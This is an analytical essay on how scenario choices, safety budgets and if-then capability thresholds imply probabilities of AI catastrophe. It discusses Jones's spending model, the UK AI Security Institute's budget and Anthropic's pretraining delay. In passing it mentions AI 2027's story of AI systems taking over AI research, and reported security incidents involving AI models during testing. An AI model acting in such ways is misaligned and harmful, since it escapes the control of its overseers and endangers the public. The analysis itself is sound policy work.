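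Adding a future can matter just as much. Suppose a panel member proposes a "very early" future, in which transformative AI arrives so soon that only the crash programme achieves much. The losses there are 40 for crash, 110 for mixed and 160 for slow. The worst regrets are now 50, 70 and 120, so the minimax regret rule switches from the mixed programme to the crash programme. Minimax also switches to the crash programme, because the worst losses are now 60, 110 and 160. Neither switch depends on how likely the new future is. A forecaster who had chosen the mixed programme at p = 40% would keep it unless the very early future had a probability above about 5%.

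### Counting one future several times

Now suppose the agency has four scenarios and treats a loss of 50 or less as good enough. Three of the scenarios are variants of the same future, with the same losses. They might differ in which country builds transformative AI first.

| Scenario list | Crash passes | Mixed passes | Slow passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One early, three late | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
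| Three early, one late | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The crash programme goes from worst to best although nobody has learned anything about timing. Counting passes amounts to setting p at 25% on the first list and 75% on the second. Averaging the losses has the same problem. The slow programme has the lowest average loss on the first list, at 32.5, and the crash programme has the lowest on the second, at 30.

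Duplicate scenarios have no effect on minimax or minimax regret, because a copy can't make the worst case worse. So an agency that counts or averages scenarios should look for near-copies in its list, and one that uses a worst-case rule should closely examine its most extreme entries.

Near-copies of a scenario can build up in a collection without anyone intending it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) collects emissions scenarios from many modelling teams, and people use medians from the collection to set climate targets. In *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles of opportunity*, Beath, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out that analysts who include some scenarios and exclude others are already giving them weights of 1 and 0. They propose a graded weight instead, calculated by multiplying a scenario's relevance to the question by its quality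 and dividing by a measure of how closely other scenarios resemble it.

They applied the resemblance part to 97 scenarios that keep warming to about 1.5°C. The median year for reaching net-zero greenhouse gas emissions moved from 2098 to 2088. This median was unusually sensitive because only 50 of the 97 scenarios reach net zero this century, which put it close to the last of them. Among those 50 alone, the median moved only three years, from 2071 to 2068, and many other results hardly changed.

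This correction also needs judgement, because someone has to decide which features make two scenarios similar. Beath and colleagues warn that favouring unusual scenarios may give too much weight to barely realistic technologies, and that people could choose weights to suit a story they already prefer.

### Setting the ranges

When a computer generates the scenarios, analysts give each uncertain quantity a range instead of writing a list, and the computer samples from that range, usually evenly. The ends of the range determine how much of the sample is extreme, although sampling evenly looks neutral.

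Suppose the slow programme's institutions will be ready at the start of 2035, so any earlier arrival counts as "early". If analysts sample arrival years evenly from 2027 to 2046, 8 of the 20 years are early, so p is 40% and the mixed programme has the lowest average loss. A colleague who thinks this range is too narrow extends it to 2066. Now 8 of 40 years are early, so p is 20% and the slow programme does best. If the range stops at 2039 instead, p is about 62% and the crash programme does best. The colleague probably wanted to be more open-minded about late arrival, and may not have noticed that extending the range halved the weight on early arrival.

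The result also depends on which quantity the analysts sample. Suppose the remaining work would take 20 years at today's pace, and the pace could be anywhere from 1 to 20 times today's. Transformative AI arrives within eight years in 92% of scenarios if they sample the pace evenly, but in only 37% if they sample the number of years evenly from 1 to 20, even though both samples cover the same futures.

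Analysts also have to decide whether the quantities move together. For example, if they sample the speed of progress, the secrecy of AI companies and the level of international tension independently, all three are in the worse half of their ranges in one scenario out of eight. If the three actually always rise and fall together, the proportion should be one in two.

### What happened when researchers tested this

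Practitioners of Robust Decision Making and related methods know about the problem. *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (Reed, 2020) describes the "scenario neutral" assumption. Analysts first treat all the sampled futures as equally likely, find out which of them cause trouble, and only then discuss with the people affected how likely those are. This works only if the initial sampling doesn't influence which futures seem to matter.

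In 2020, Julianne Quinn, Reed and their colleagues tested the effect of scenario choice in the Upper Colorado River Basin, where hundreds of farms, towns and companies hold water rights. They modelled how droughts would affect these users under four experimental designs. One design drew on historical records, one on reconstructions of the distant past, one on climate projections, and one on all three (Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues, 2022, *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*). According to a summary in Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine, the choice of design could greatly change which users ran short of water and which warning signs planners should monitor. Quinn's team recommended that planners use several competing designs, because nobody can know which scenarios are the most plausible. Reed concludes that there is "no strictly neutral way" to explore such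 problems.

Julia Reis and Julie Shortridge examined the assumed distributions more directly. They repeated a Robust Decision Making analysis of a reservoir system in Ethiopia four times, sampling the climate and economic inputs from a uniform distribution, a normal (bell-shaped) one, and wider versions of each. They scored the options on how much of farmers' demand for water they met and on their economic value. As expected, the wider distributions gave lower robustness scores, because more of the sample was extreme. The choice of distribution also affected which conditions the analysis identified as dangerous for the most robust option. Reis and Shortridge recommend wide, uniform ranges. These are good for finding out how a plan could fail but less helpful for scoring plans, because the share of futures in which a plan succeeds still depends on how wide the ranges are.

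*Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) reports the most encouraging result for defenders of these methods. It uses a standard hypothetical problem in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year for 100 years. Pollution makes the town richer, but too much pushes the lake past a tipping point. Five things are uncertain, including how fast the lake cleans itself and how much pollution arrives naturally.

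McPhail's team compared 4,611 pollution plans using 300 sets of 20 to 100 scenarios. Some sets covered the possibilities evenly, some ran from the best conditions to the worst, and some clustered around four distinct futures, as climate planners' sets often do. The researchers scored every plan on 11 measures of robustness, including minimax regret and a version of Starr's criterion. Switching from one kind of set to another generally changed the scores by more than 10%, and the number of scenarios in a set usually mattered much less than how they were distributed. But the ranking of the plans stayed nearly the same for most measures. The main exceptions were measures based on the shape of the distribution of results, and a best-case measure on which most plans tied.

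If a plan ranks first under every reasonable set of scenarios, any weights implied by the chosen set don't affect the decision. This helps defenders of policies that claim to need no forecast, because critics who find a hidden weight still have to show that a different weight would change the decision.

But the lake result may not carry over to AI. McPhail and colleagues say it is probably specific to their case. They also ranked the plans on one outcome at a time: the highest level of pollution, how often the lake stayed below the danger point, or the economic benefit. A plan that releases less pollution every year leaves the lake cleaner in every scenario, so it's not surprising that rankings by cleanliness were stable. The choice of scenarios should matter most in a case like the agency's, where losses combine harm, money and forgone benefits in one number and different programmes do well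 in opposite futures.

The similarity measure also averages over every pair of plans, and 4,611 plans make more than 10 million pairs. Two rankings can agree on 95% of these pairs and still put different plans first. An agency choosing one of three programmes needs to know whether the top one changes.

The choice of scenarios can change which plan does better. McPhail and colleagues cite a 2012 study of airport planning by Jan Kwakkel and two co-authors, in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptive one across a narrow range of future demand, but worse across a wide range. The choice between a crash programme and slow institution-building resembles the airport case more than the lake case.

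Ciullo and colleagues studied which flood defence option ranked first along the Po in northern Italy, where nobody knows exactly how high the water must rise before a given levee breaks. They ran their model 4,500 times, sampling the breaking point evenly from the top of each levee to two metres below it. For each protected area, they compared leaving the levees alone, raising them and strengthening them. They scored each option by its chance of keeping damage from a rare flood below a set limit.

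They then recalculated the scores under 15 other beliefs about where levees break, without rerunning the model. They weighted each run by its probability under the new belief divided by its probability under the original sampling. If a belief makes a certain breaking point twice as likely as even sampling does, every run with that breaking point counts double.

Five areas flooded in the model. In two of them, the option that came first under even sampling also came first under all 15 alternative beliefs. In another two, the best option switched between raising the levees and leaving them alone, depending on the belief. In the fifth, even sampling favoured strengthening the levees, with an 81% chance of staying below the limit against 75% for each of the other two options, but raising them came first under all 15 beliefs. These results come from a simplified model that counts only damage to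 homes, and the researchers chose the 15 beliefs for illustration. Still, an engineer who treated even sampling as neutral would have strengthened the levees in the fifth area, even though that option did not come first under any of the beliefs tested.

Some defenders accepted long ago that their methods depend on such choices. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) say that analysts must judge subjectively which models, input ranges and strategies to consider, and they advise reviewers to ask which plausible models, ranges or strategies are missing. They also distinguish between using probability to state how likely something is and using it to state a condition, for example that policy A beats policy B for anyone who thinks the climate is more likely to have a high sensitivity to carbon dioxide than a low one. The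 switching probabilities in the AI example are conditional statements of this kind, but a claim that a policy succeeds in 80% of scenarios is not, because the 80% depends on which scenarios were sampled.

### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate scientists argued about this more than 20 years ago. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, grouped around four stories about how the world might develop. It named none as the most likely and gave none a probability, but it still chose which futures to include. It left out what it called outlying "surprise" or "disaster" scenarios. It also left out futures in which the world economy collapses, on the grounds that emissions might then be low and that people would have more immediate problems than the climate. That choice is sensible for a report on emissions, but it would be dangerous for somebody using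 the same scenarios to plan food reserves.

Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, argued that people have to assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it. Two months later, in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied that researchers should study all potential outcomes and stop trying to guess which is most likely. Nakicenovic had led the work on the IPCC's scenarios.

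The argument continued as the IPCC prepared its next assessment. Supporters of probabilities said that if experts declined to provide them, decision-makers would make up their own for political reasons. Lempert and colleagues, including Nakicenovic, answered that experts' probabilities might describe the world badly, and that politicians would believe whichever ones suited their values. They also worried that people would treat any published distribution as a fact about the future, even if it had been offered tentatively.

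The supporters' warning turned out to be justified. The IPCC's 2013–14 assessment used four new pathways, again without probabilities. The highest, RCP8.5, assumed very heavy use of coal and no new climate policy. Its designers meant it as the high end of what might happen without such policy, but many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual" and treated it as the expected outcome. In January 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized this in *Nature* and asked for more realistic scenarios with probabilities attached.

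Researchers on deep uncertainty replied in a letter, *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis for a climate risk assessment* (2020). They wanted decision-makers to look for responses that work across many scenarios and can be adjusted later. They thought this would also avoid the delay that comes from planning around a single scenario.

The letter may be right about how to plan, but it doesn't deal with how people read scenarios. Readers wanted to know which pathway to expect, and when the experts didn't say, many settled on the highest. Probabilities published in 2001 might have been badly wrong, as Grübler and Nakicenovic feared, but a rough statement that the highest pathway was unlikely would have prevented much of the confusion. The designers of scenarios for the next generation of climate models have done something similar by labelling scenarios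 by purpose. A high one is for exploring extreme risks, and a medium one follows current policies.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* had a similar problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published it in April 2025 as a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than humans by the end of 2027. Many readers took the title as a prediction. At the time, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, so both thought events would probably take longer than in the story.

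According to a co-author, 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, and changing the year in a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. The other authors had somewhat later forecasts but thought 2027 was plausible and close to the most likely course of events. The comparison with RCP8.5 is limited because *AI 2027* described something near the middle of its lead author's expectations.

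A detailed story also tends to be earlier than its authors' median forecast, because it is made up of specific events and leaves out delays that nobody can name in advance. Somebody who expects a project to take six months may be able to list only four months of steps, with the other two allowed for such delays. Anyone who builds scenarios by writing plausible stories, for AI or anything else, is therefore likely to end up with a set in which things happen too fast.

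People disagreed about whether 2027 was a good choice. One critic would have preferred a date between 2028 and 2030, fearing that the public would dismiss the authors' other warnings if 2027 passed uneventfully. Others thought it reasonable to warn people about something serious that might happen soon, even if it was less than 50% likely. Both views make sense for a publication meant to get people's attention. But a planning agency that adds the story to its list of scenarios needs to know how much weight to give it.

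Kokotajlo's own estimates were much more spread out than the title suggests. A later version gave a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for later. If an agency listed *AI 2027* with three slower scenarios and counted them equally, it would give very early arrival a weight of 25%. That is close to Kokotajlo's 28%, but far more than somebody with a central date of 2047 would accept. The agency would have taken a side in the dispute about timelines by choosing how many slower scenarios to include.

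### Exploratory modelling for AI policy

A 2026 proposal would replace such stories with computer-generated scenarios. It calls for an open-source model of AI governance that can produce tens of thousands of futures, so that think tanks can test their policies on them. The inputs would include geopolitical shocks, damage to chip supply chains, the state of US government institutions and the positions of other countries. The think tanks would follow the steps of Robust Decision Making, and where a policy kept failing, they could also agree on warning signs and prepare a response. The proposal presents this as a way to do without probabilities and to find policies that work almost regardless of what happens.

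The author compares this to preparing for a game of Othello by trying a few general strategies on billions of simulated games. The comparison is helpful, but an AI modeller has to make up the rules, whereas the rules of Othello already determine which games are possible. Even in Othello, the share of games a strategy wins depends on the simulated opponents. A strategy that usually beats random players may lose to nearly every expert, so the designer weights the results by choosing how many of each to include.

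For AI, the range of arrival dates would be one of the most important choices. As the earlier example showed, the programme that looks best can change depending on whether the range ends in 2039, 2046 or 2066. The modeller also has to decide whether to include a future in which progress stops, how much warning governments get, and whether fast progress tends to come with international tension. The researchers on the Po could at least use the top of the levee as a limit. AI has no comparable physical limit or long historical record, so the modeller would probably base the ranges on their own views or on published forecasts. People who disagree about timelines would then disagree about which inputs to use.

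According to the proposal, warning signs pose a related difficulty. Companies and governments have reasons to keep their progress secret, so a sign may become visible only when it's already time to act. Think tanks would then have to choose many futures to prepare for that never come about.

The model could still show think tanks ways of failing that they hadn't thought of, and for that purpose it doesn't matter much how often each one appears in the sample. If its builders also published every run, users could reweight the results as Ciullo's team did. People with short timelines and people with long ones could then apply their own probabilities to the same 50,000 futures and see whether they would choose different policies.

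Reweighting can correct for duplicates and for a range with too many late dates, but it can't restore a future the builders left out, because that future has no runs to reweight. The builders should therefore sample more widely than they think reasonable, including arrival dates most of them consider absurd, and let users decide how much those futures count.

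## What does a safety budget imply about the odds of catastrophe?

A safety budget is easier to convert into an implied probability than most policies are, because its cost is already a sum of money. Suppose a government can spend c on a measure against a catastrophe that would cost L and has probability p without the measure. If the measure removes a fraction r of that risk, it reduces the expected loss by rpL. It is worth funding when rpL is greater than c, or equivalently when p is greater than c/(rL). This break-even probability is the switching probability between spending the money and keeping it.

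If the measure costs $1 billion and removes 1% of the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe, then rL is $100 billion and the break-even probability is 1%. If it removes 10% of the risk, the break-even probability is 0.1%. Timelines still matter even though the formula contains no date, because p is the chance of a catastrophe while the measure still works. People who expect transformative AI long after the measure stops working will give a lower p.

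The formula also gives the agency's switching probability of about 31% (20/65). Moving from the slow programme to the mixed one loses 20 points but prevents 65 points of harm if transformative AI comes early, a net gain of 45 in that case.

### Why only the last dollar is informative

Moving from the mixed programme to the crash programme gives up another 30 points and prevents the loss of another 65, so the agency's other switching probability is 30/65, or about 46%. An adviser who compared the crash programme directly with the slow one would get 50/130, or about 38%, which averages the lower switching probability of the first step with the higher one of the second. At p = 42%, the crash programme beats the slow one, but the agency should still stop at the mixed programme because the second step is worthwhile only above 46%.

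If officials fund the most useful measures first, the last dollar in a safety budget implies a higher probability of catastrophe than the average dollar does. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and the first $1 billion of spending removes 10% of the risk while the second removes 1%. The full $2 billion breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is about 0.18%, but the second billion breaks even only at 1%. A government that spends both, and judges each billion by its own costs and benefits, is therefore acting as if the probability were at least 1%. Dividing the total cost by the total benefit gives too low a figure.

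Even the last dollar spent gives only a lower bound on p, because any higher value of p would also justify spending it. An upper bound has to come from spending the government refused. If a third billion would have removed 0.2% of the risk and ministers refused it as poor value, they were acting as if p were below 5%. Outsiders can usually see what a government spends but seldom learn what it refused or why.

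### Jones's model of how much to spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones assumes a level of risk and calculates the right budget, rather than inferring the risk from a budget. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) models a typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. The danger comes once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the main case, and anyone who survives it lives out a normal life. The person keeps spending on safety until another dollar of consumption would be worth as much as the risk reduction it could buy.

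In the model, spending x leaves a risk of (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx), where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that share. Jones sets α by asking how much of the removable risk spending a full year's GDP would eliminate.

His main case assumes a 1% risk, half of which money could remove. It also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. In line with US government practice, he values a life at $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. He gives no weight to future generations.

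With these inputs, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best budget falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is half as large and rises to 23.2% if it is twice as large. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including risks between 0 and 2%. The average budget was 8.1% of GDP. About 65% of the runs justified spending at least 1% of GDP, and 33% justified spending nothing, mostly because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

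But these budgets are higher than Jones's own assumptions justify. He calculates that eliminating a 1% risk would be worth about 1.2 years' income. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs nearly 1.6 years' income and removes only a third of the risk, a benefit worth about 0.4 years' income. The error seems to come from his equation for the best budget, which includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. Correcting this makes the break-even risk ten times as high.

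| Change to the main case | Jones's best budget (share of GDP) | Break-even risk in his equation | Break-even risk with ten years' cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.59% | 5.9% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.73% | 7.3% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.10% | 1.0% |

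After the correction, a 1% risk justifies no spending in the main case, and most of the simulation runs would also give zero. A 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP, and a 10% risk justifies 15.8%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. So people who accept the survey's figures can still use the model to argue for very large budgets.

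Jones's remark, quoted in Quality Digest, that people would take economically large actions "even if the probability is 1%" is harder to defend because it needs a further assumption. If the person in the model also cared about one future generation, in the way he proposes, the corrected break-even risk would fall to about 0.8%, and a 1% risk would justify spending about 2.7% of GDP a year.

The last row of the table shows another difficulty with inferring beliefs from budgets. When money becomes much more effective at reducing risk, the best budget falls from 15.8% to 12.5% of GDP, because a smaller sum achieves most of the possible reduction. Someone who proposes a modest budget may therefore think the danger is serious but cheap to reduce.

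Growiec and Prettner (2025) also reach a large figure, using a different method. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they find that a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even at the low odds given by Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who is among the least worried experts. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But their calculation assumes that the payment guarantees a good outcome, so r is 100%. Nobody knows how to achieve that, and a planner would give up far less to remove only a hundredth of the risk.

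In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue more generally that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much higher government spending on preventing catastrophes, without any special concern for the distant future. This is plausible where governments know of cheap measures they haven't yet funded. A larger L strengthens the argument, but even a huge L can't justify spending on measures that don't work.

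### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, a public body that tests the most powerful AI models before their release, puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. Calculating the break-even probability also requires choosing L and r. L could be £3 trillion, roughly a year of British GDP, or £140 trillion, which values the lives of 70 million residents at £2 million each. The table gives the break-even probability for each L, where p is the chance of a catastrophe that this year's work could help to prevent.

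| Share of the risk that a year's funding removes | Break-even p if L is £3 trillion | Break-even p if L is £140 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.22% | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 2.2% | 0.05% |
| 0.01% | 22% | 0.5% |

The same £66 million can imply a break-even probability of 22% or of 1 in 20,000. Nobody has measured r, and a tenfold error in it would be unsurprising. The cost is also uncertain, because the institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. If it used £66 million worth of these a year on top of its funding, every break-even probability in the table would double. Counting the other benefits of its work, such as finding security flaws, would lower the probabilities.

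A budget increase approximates the last pound spent better than the whole budget does. In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If that money removes 0.1% of the risk of a £3 trillion loss, it breaks even when the probability of that loss is 4%. Ministers may have raised their estimate of p or of r since the previous budget, but no one can tell which from the increase alone.

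Jones's model shows why a small budget is especially poor evidence of how large ministers think the risk is. With his main inputs and the corrected cost, the best budget rises from nothing to 1% of GDP as the risk rises from about 2.4% to 2.6%. One per cent of British GDP would be about £30 billion, or 450 times the institute's annual funding, so a government that followed the model could increase its spending that much after raising its estimate of the risk only slightly. A critic who takes a tiny budget as proof that ministers think the risk is negligible could therefore be badly wrong, because ministers may think it is just below the level at which large spending becomes worthwhile.

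### Delay as spending

An AI company can also give up time for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced two such measures in November 2026, alongside proposals for legislation to slow the most advanced AI development. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the larger one. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

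The other measure is a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment, which Amodei describes as an experiment. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems at an increasing pace. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

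The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects of these measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because other research continues in the meantime. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, the wait would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

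Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to study delays to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly less capable.

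The break-even formula also needs the cost of the delay. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, or about $9.3 billion every six weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Existing models still sell during the delay, so the company loses only the revenue the next model would have added. If that is a fifth of current revenue, the cost is about $1.9 billion. The lost profit could be smaller because new models are expensive to run. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company made an operating loss that quarter. The lost profit could also be larger if customers moved to a rival and stayed there.

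The benefit depends on what people would do with the extra time. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose that one extra year would halve the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe, and that shorter delays help in proportion. Then the 2.5 days estimated by the AI Futures Project would remove about 0.34% of the risk, and the delay would be worth $1.9 billion only if p is above about 5.5%. If the six-week delay really postponed dangerous capabilities by six weeks, the break-even probability would be about 0.33%. Somebody who put p at 1% would therefore approve of the delay if it postponed those capabilities by six weeks, but oppose it if it postponed them by only 2.5 days.

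The delay may still be worthwhile for the reasons Amodei gave. If six weeks of work on security and alignment removed 1% of the risk, the break-even probability would be about 1.9%, even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. The 2-to-3-day estimate covers only how much later those capabilities would arrive, so critics who cite it as proof that the delay is pointless overlook the delay's main purpose, which is to allow time for that work.

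It is also possible that the delay cost Anthropic very little. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining some models and would now use its computers for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. If so, c is close to zero and almost any p justifies the decision. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors expected a loss of billions.

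Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's earlier proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now says that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He wants AI development to stop. Lifland and his colleagues also want a pause, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

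This disagreement could be about r rather than p. Someone who puts p at 20% and accepts the assumptions above should want much more than six weeks, because each further day would also do more good than harm. But Amodei could hold the same p and still stop at six weeks if he thought further delay would mainly let less careful companies catch up. He believes Anthropic can raise standards across the industry more effectively when it leads. On that view, r falls as the delay gets longer and may eventually become negative.

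Amodei also objects to treating AI development as a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. The formula allows for this, since r measures how much one of those choices changes the risk. But p depends on everybody else's choices, so Anthropic can't estimate the value of its delay without predicting how its rivals will respond.

### Do budgets mostly reflect politics and capacity?

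Many people who have worked in government would object that nobody sets budgets this way. Ministers respond to pressure, and an agency can spend only what it has the staff to use. The extra money for the AI Security Institute supports the objection, since Hürriyet Daily News reports that it followed security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, which had increased the pressure on governments to act. Most of the benefits of preventing a global catastrophe also go to other countries, which gives each government a reason to let others pay.

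Covid provides a rough test, because people had reasonable estimates of the death rate. Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to the pandemic. He and two colleagues had earlier calculated that Americans should be willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid a disease that killed 0.44% of them. At the same ratio, they should pay 4% of GDP to avoid a death rate of about 0.06%. An analyst who knew only the spending would therefore have concluded that Americans put the risk at 0.06% or more. This lower bound is correct, but it is about a seventh of the estimate at the time. Jones says there is little sense that the 4% was the right amount.

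So the objection is right about beliefs, and for AI, where r is much less certain, the inference is even weaker. But a minister can't use it to defend £66 million as the right budget whatever the odds of catastrophe. If p is 1% and L is £140 trillion, another £66 million would be worth spending if it removed 1/21,000 of the risk. To call the present budget right, the minister has to say that the extra money would remove a smaller share of the risk, or that p or L is lower.

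The extra money might achieve less. If the institute can't find more people able to test advanced AI models, a larger budget would remove almost no risk, and the current one could be right even if the probability of catastrophe is high. Officials can check this by looking at unfilled posts and rejected applicants, without agreeing on a timeline. If good candidates are available and the treasury preferred to spend the money elsewhere, the minister needs to defend that preference, and the defence will depend on how likely a catastrophe is.

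## What does a threshold assume about the future?

A government that is unsure whether to spend more on safety now could promise to act later, if AI systems become dangerous. AI developers have made such promises, called if-then commitments, since 2023. They take the form "if a model can do X, then protection Y must be in place", and the developer usually also promises to hold the model back until the protection is ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, makes the case for it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example is a model whose advice would give a novice a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer would have to prevent users from getting this help and terrorists from stealing the model's weights.

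The commitment contains no date, so Karnofsky thinks people can accept it without agreeing on whether the danger is imminent. Someone who expects the ability soon will expect strict safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it is decades away will expect the commitment to require little more than testing in the meantime.

The agency example shows that this argument has considerable merit. Suppose the agency adds a fourth option of starting with the slow programme and switching to emergency measures if tests show that transformative AI is near. If the AI comes late, there is no alarm and the loss is 10, as in the slow programme. If it comes early and the alarm is in time, the loss is 40. This conditional plan beats the mixed programme in both futures and is never worse than the slow one, so the agency can discard both without any view about p, the probability of early arrival. The crash programme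 is the only remaining alternative, and it is better only if p is above about 71%.

The alarm might come too late, though, and then the loss is 100. Let q be the chance that it comes in time if transformative AI arrives early. The plan's expected loss in the early future is 100 − 60q, which exceeds the mixed programme's 55 unless q is at least 75%. If q is 25%, the mixed programme is again best when p is between 40% and about 46%. So the agency has mostly replaced an estimate of p with an estimate of q. This is often an improvement, because officials can study tests and preparation times. But q is also a probability, and it depends on how fast AI improves.

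### The cost of errors

A test rarely settles whether a model is dangerous. Let d be the probability that it is, F the loss from imposing safeguards on a harmless model (a false alarm) and M the loss from failing to impose them on a dangerous one (a miss). The expected loss is F(1 − d) with safeguards and Md without them, so imposing them is justified when d is greater than F/(F + M). The agency's switching probability of about 31% between the slow and mixed programmes has the same form, with F at 20 and M at 45.

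For a catastrophic ability, the threshold could be much lower. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, acting is justified when the probability d is above 1%.

Suppose a model gets a test result that is ten times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. By Bayes' rule, the result multiplies the odds of danger by ten. To reach odds of 1 to 99, an official therefore needs prior odds of only 1 to 990, or a probability of about 0.1%. An official with a prior of 0.01% should wait for a result about 100 times as likely to come from a dangerous model. One with a prior of 10% should impose safeguards unless the result is more than 11 times as likely to come from a harmless model. These two officials could sign the same if-then commitment and still disagree about whether to impose safeguards after almost every test score.

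A decisive test would remove the problem, because strong enough evidence outweighs any prior except zero. Karnofsky describes such a test for weapons, in which novices would try to make and release a weapon with the model's help while a control group tried without it. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these is probably safe, but one that passes may still give poor help in a laboratory.

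In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) want developers and regulators to state openly how much risk is acceptable. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. American aviation guidance, for example, limits the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. When they wrote the paper, AI companies seemed to set capability thresholds mainly by asking whether an ability could cause a disaster, not how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, for instance when few attackers could get access to the model. It can also lead a company to accept much more risk from one ability than from another without noticing.

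A model just below Karnofsky's 10% threshold would need no new safeguards. If one group a year attempted an attack with that model's help, the annual chance of a catastrophe would be almost 10%. Koessler and colleagues mention a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, under which an accident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable if its annual probability is above 1 in 10,000. That limit would allow only about one such attempt every thousand years. Anyone who finds 10% sensible must therefore expect attempts to be extremely rare, rely on other barriers such as controls on DNA synthesis, tolerate far more risk than the transport limit allows, or want safeguards to start well before a model reaches 10%.

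Koessler and colleagues don't think risk thresholds should decide such questions alone. Estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a company that may proceed only if its estimate is low has a reason to produce a low one. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to test. This seems sensible if the company publishes both the capability threshold and the risk estimates it was derived from.

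### Lead time

Safeguards also take time to build. Suppose they take nine months, and the ability, as measured by the tests, doubles every four months. It will grow by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, while the developer prepares, so the developer has to set the trigger below the danger point by that factor. If the ability doubles every seven months, the factor is 2^(9/7), or about 2.4.

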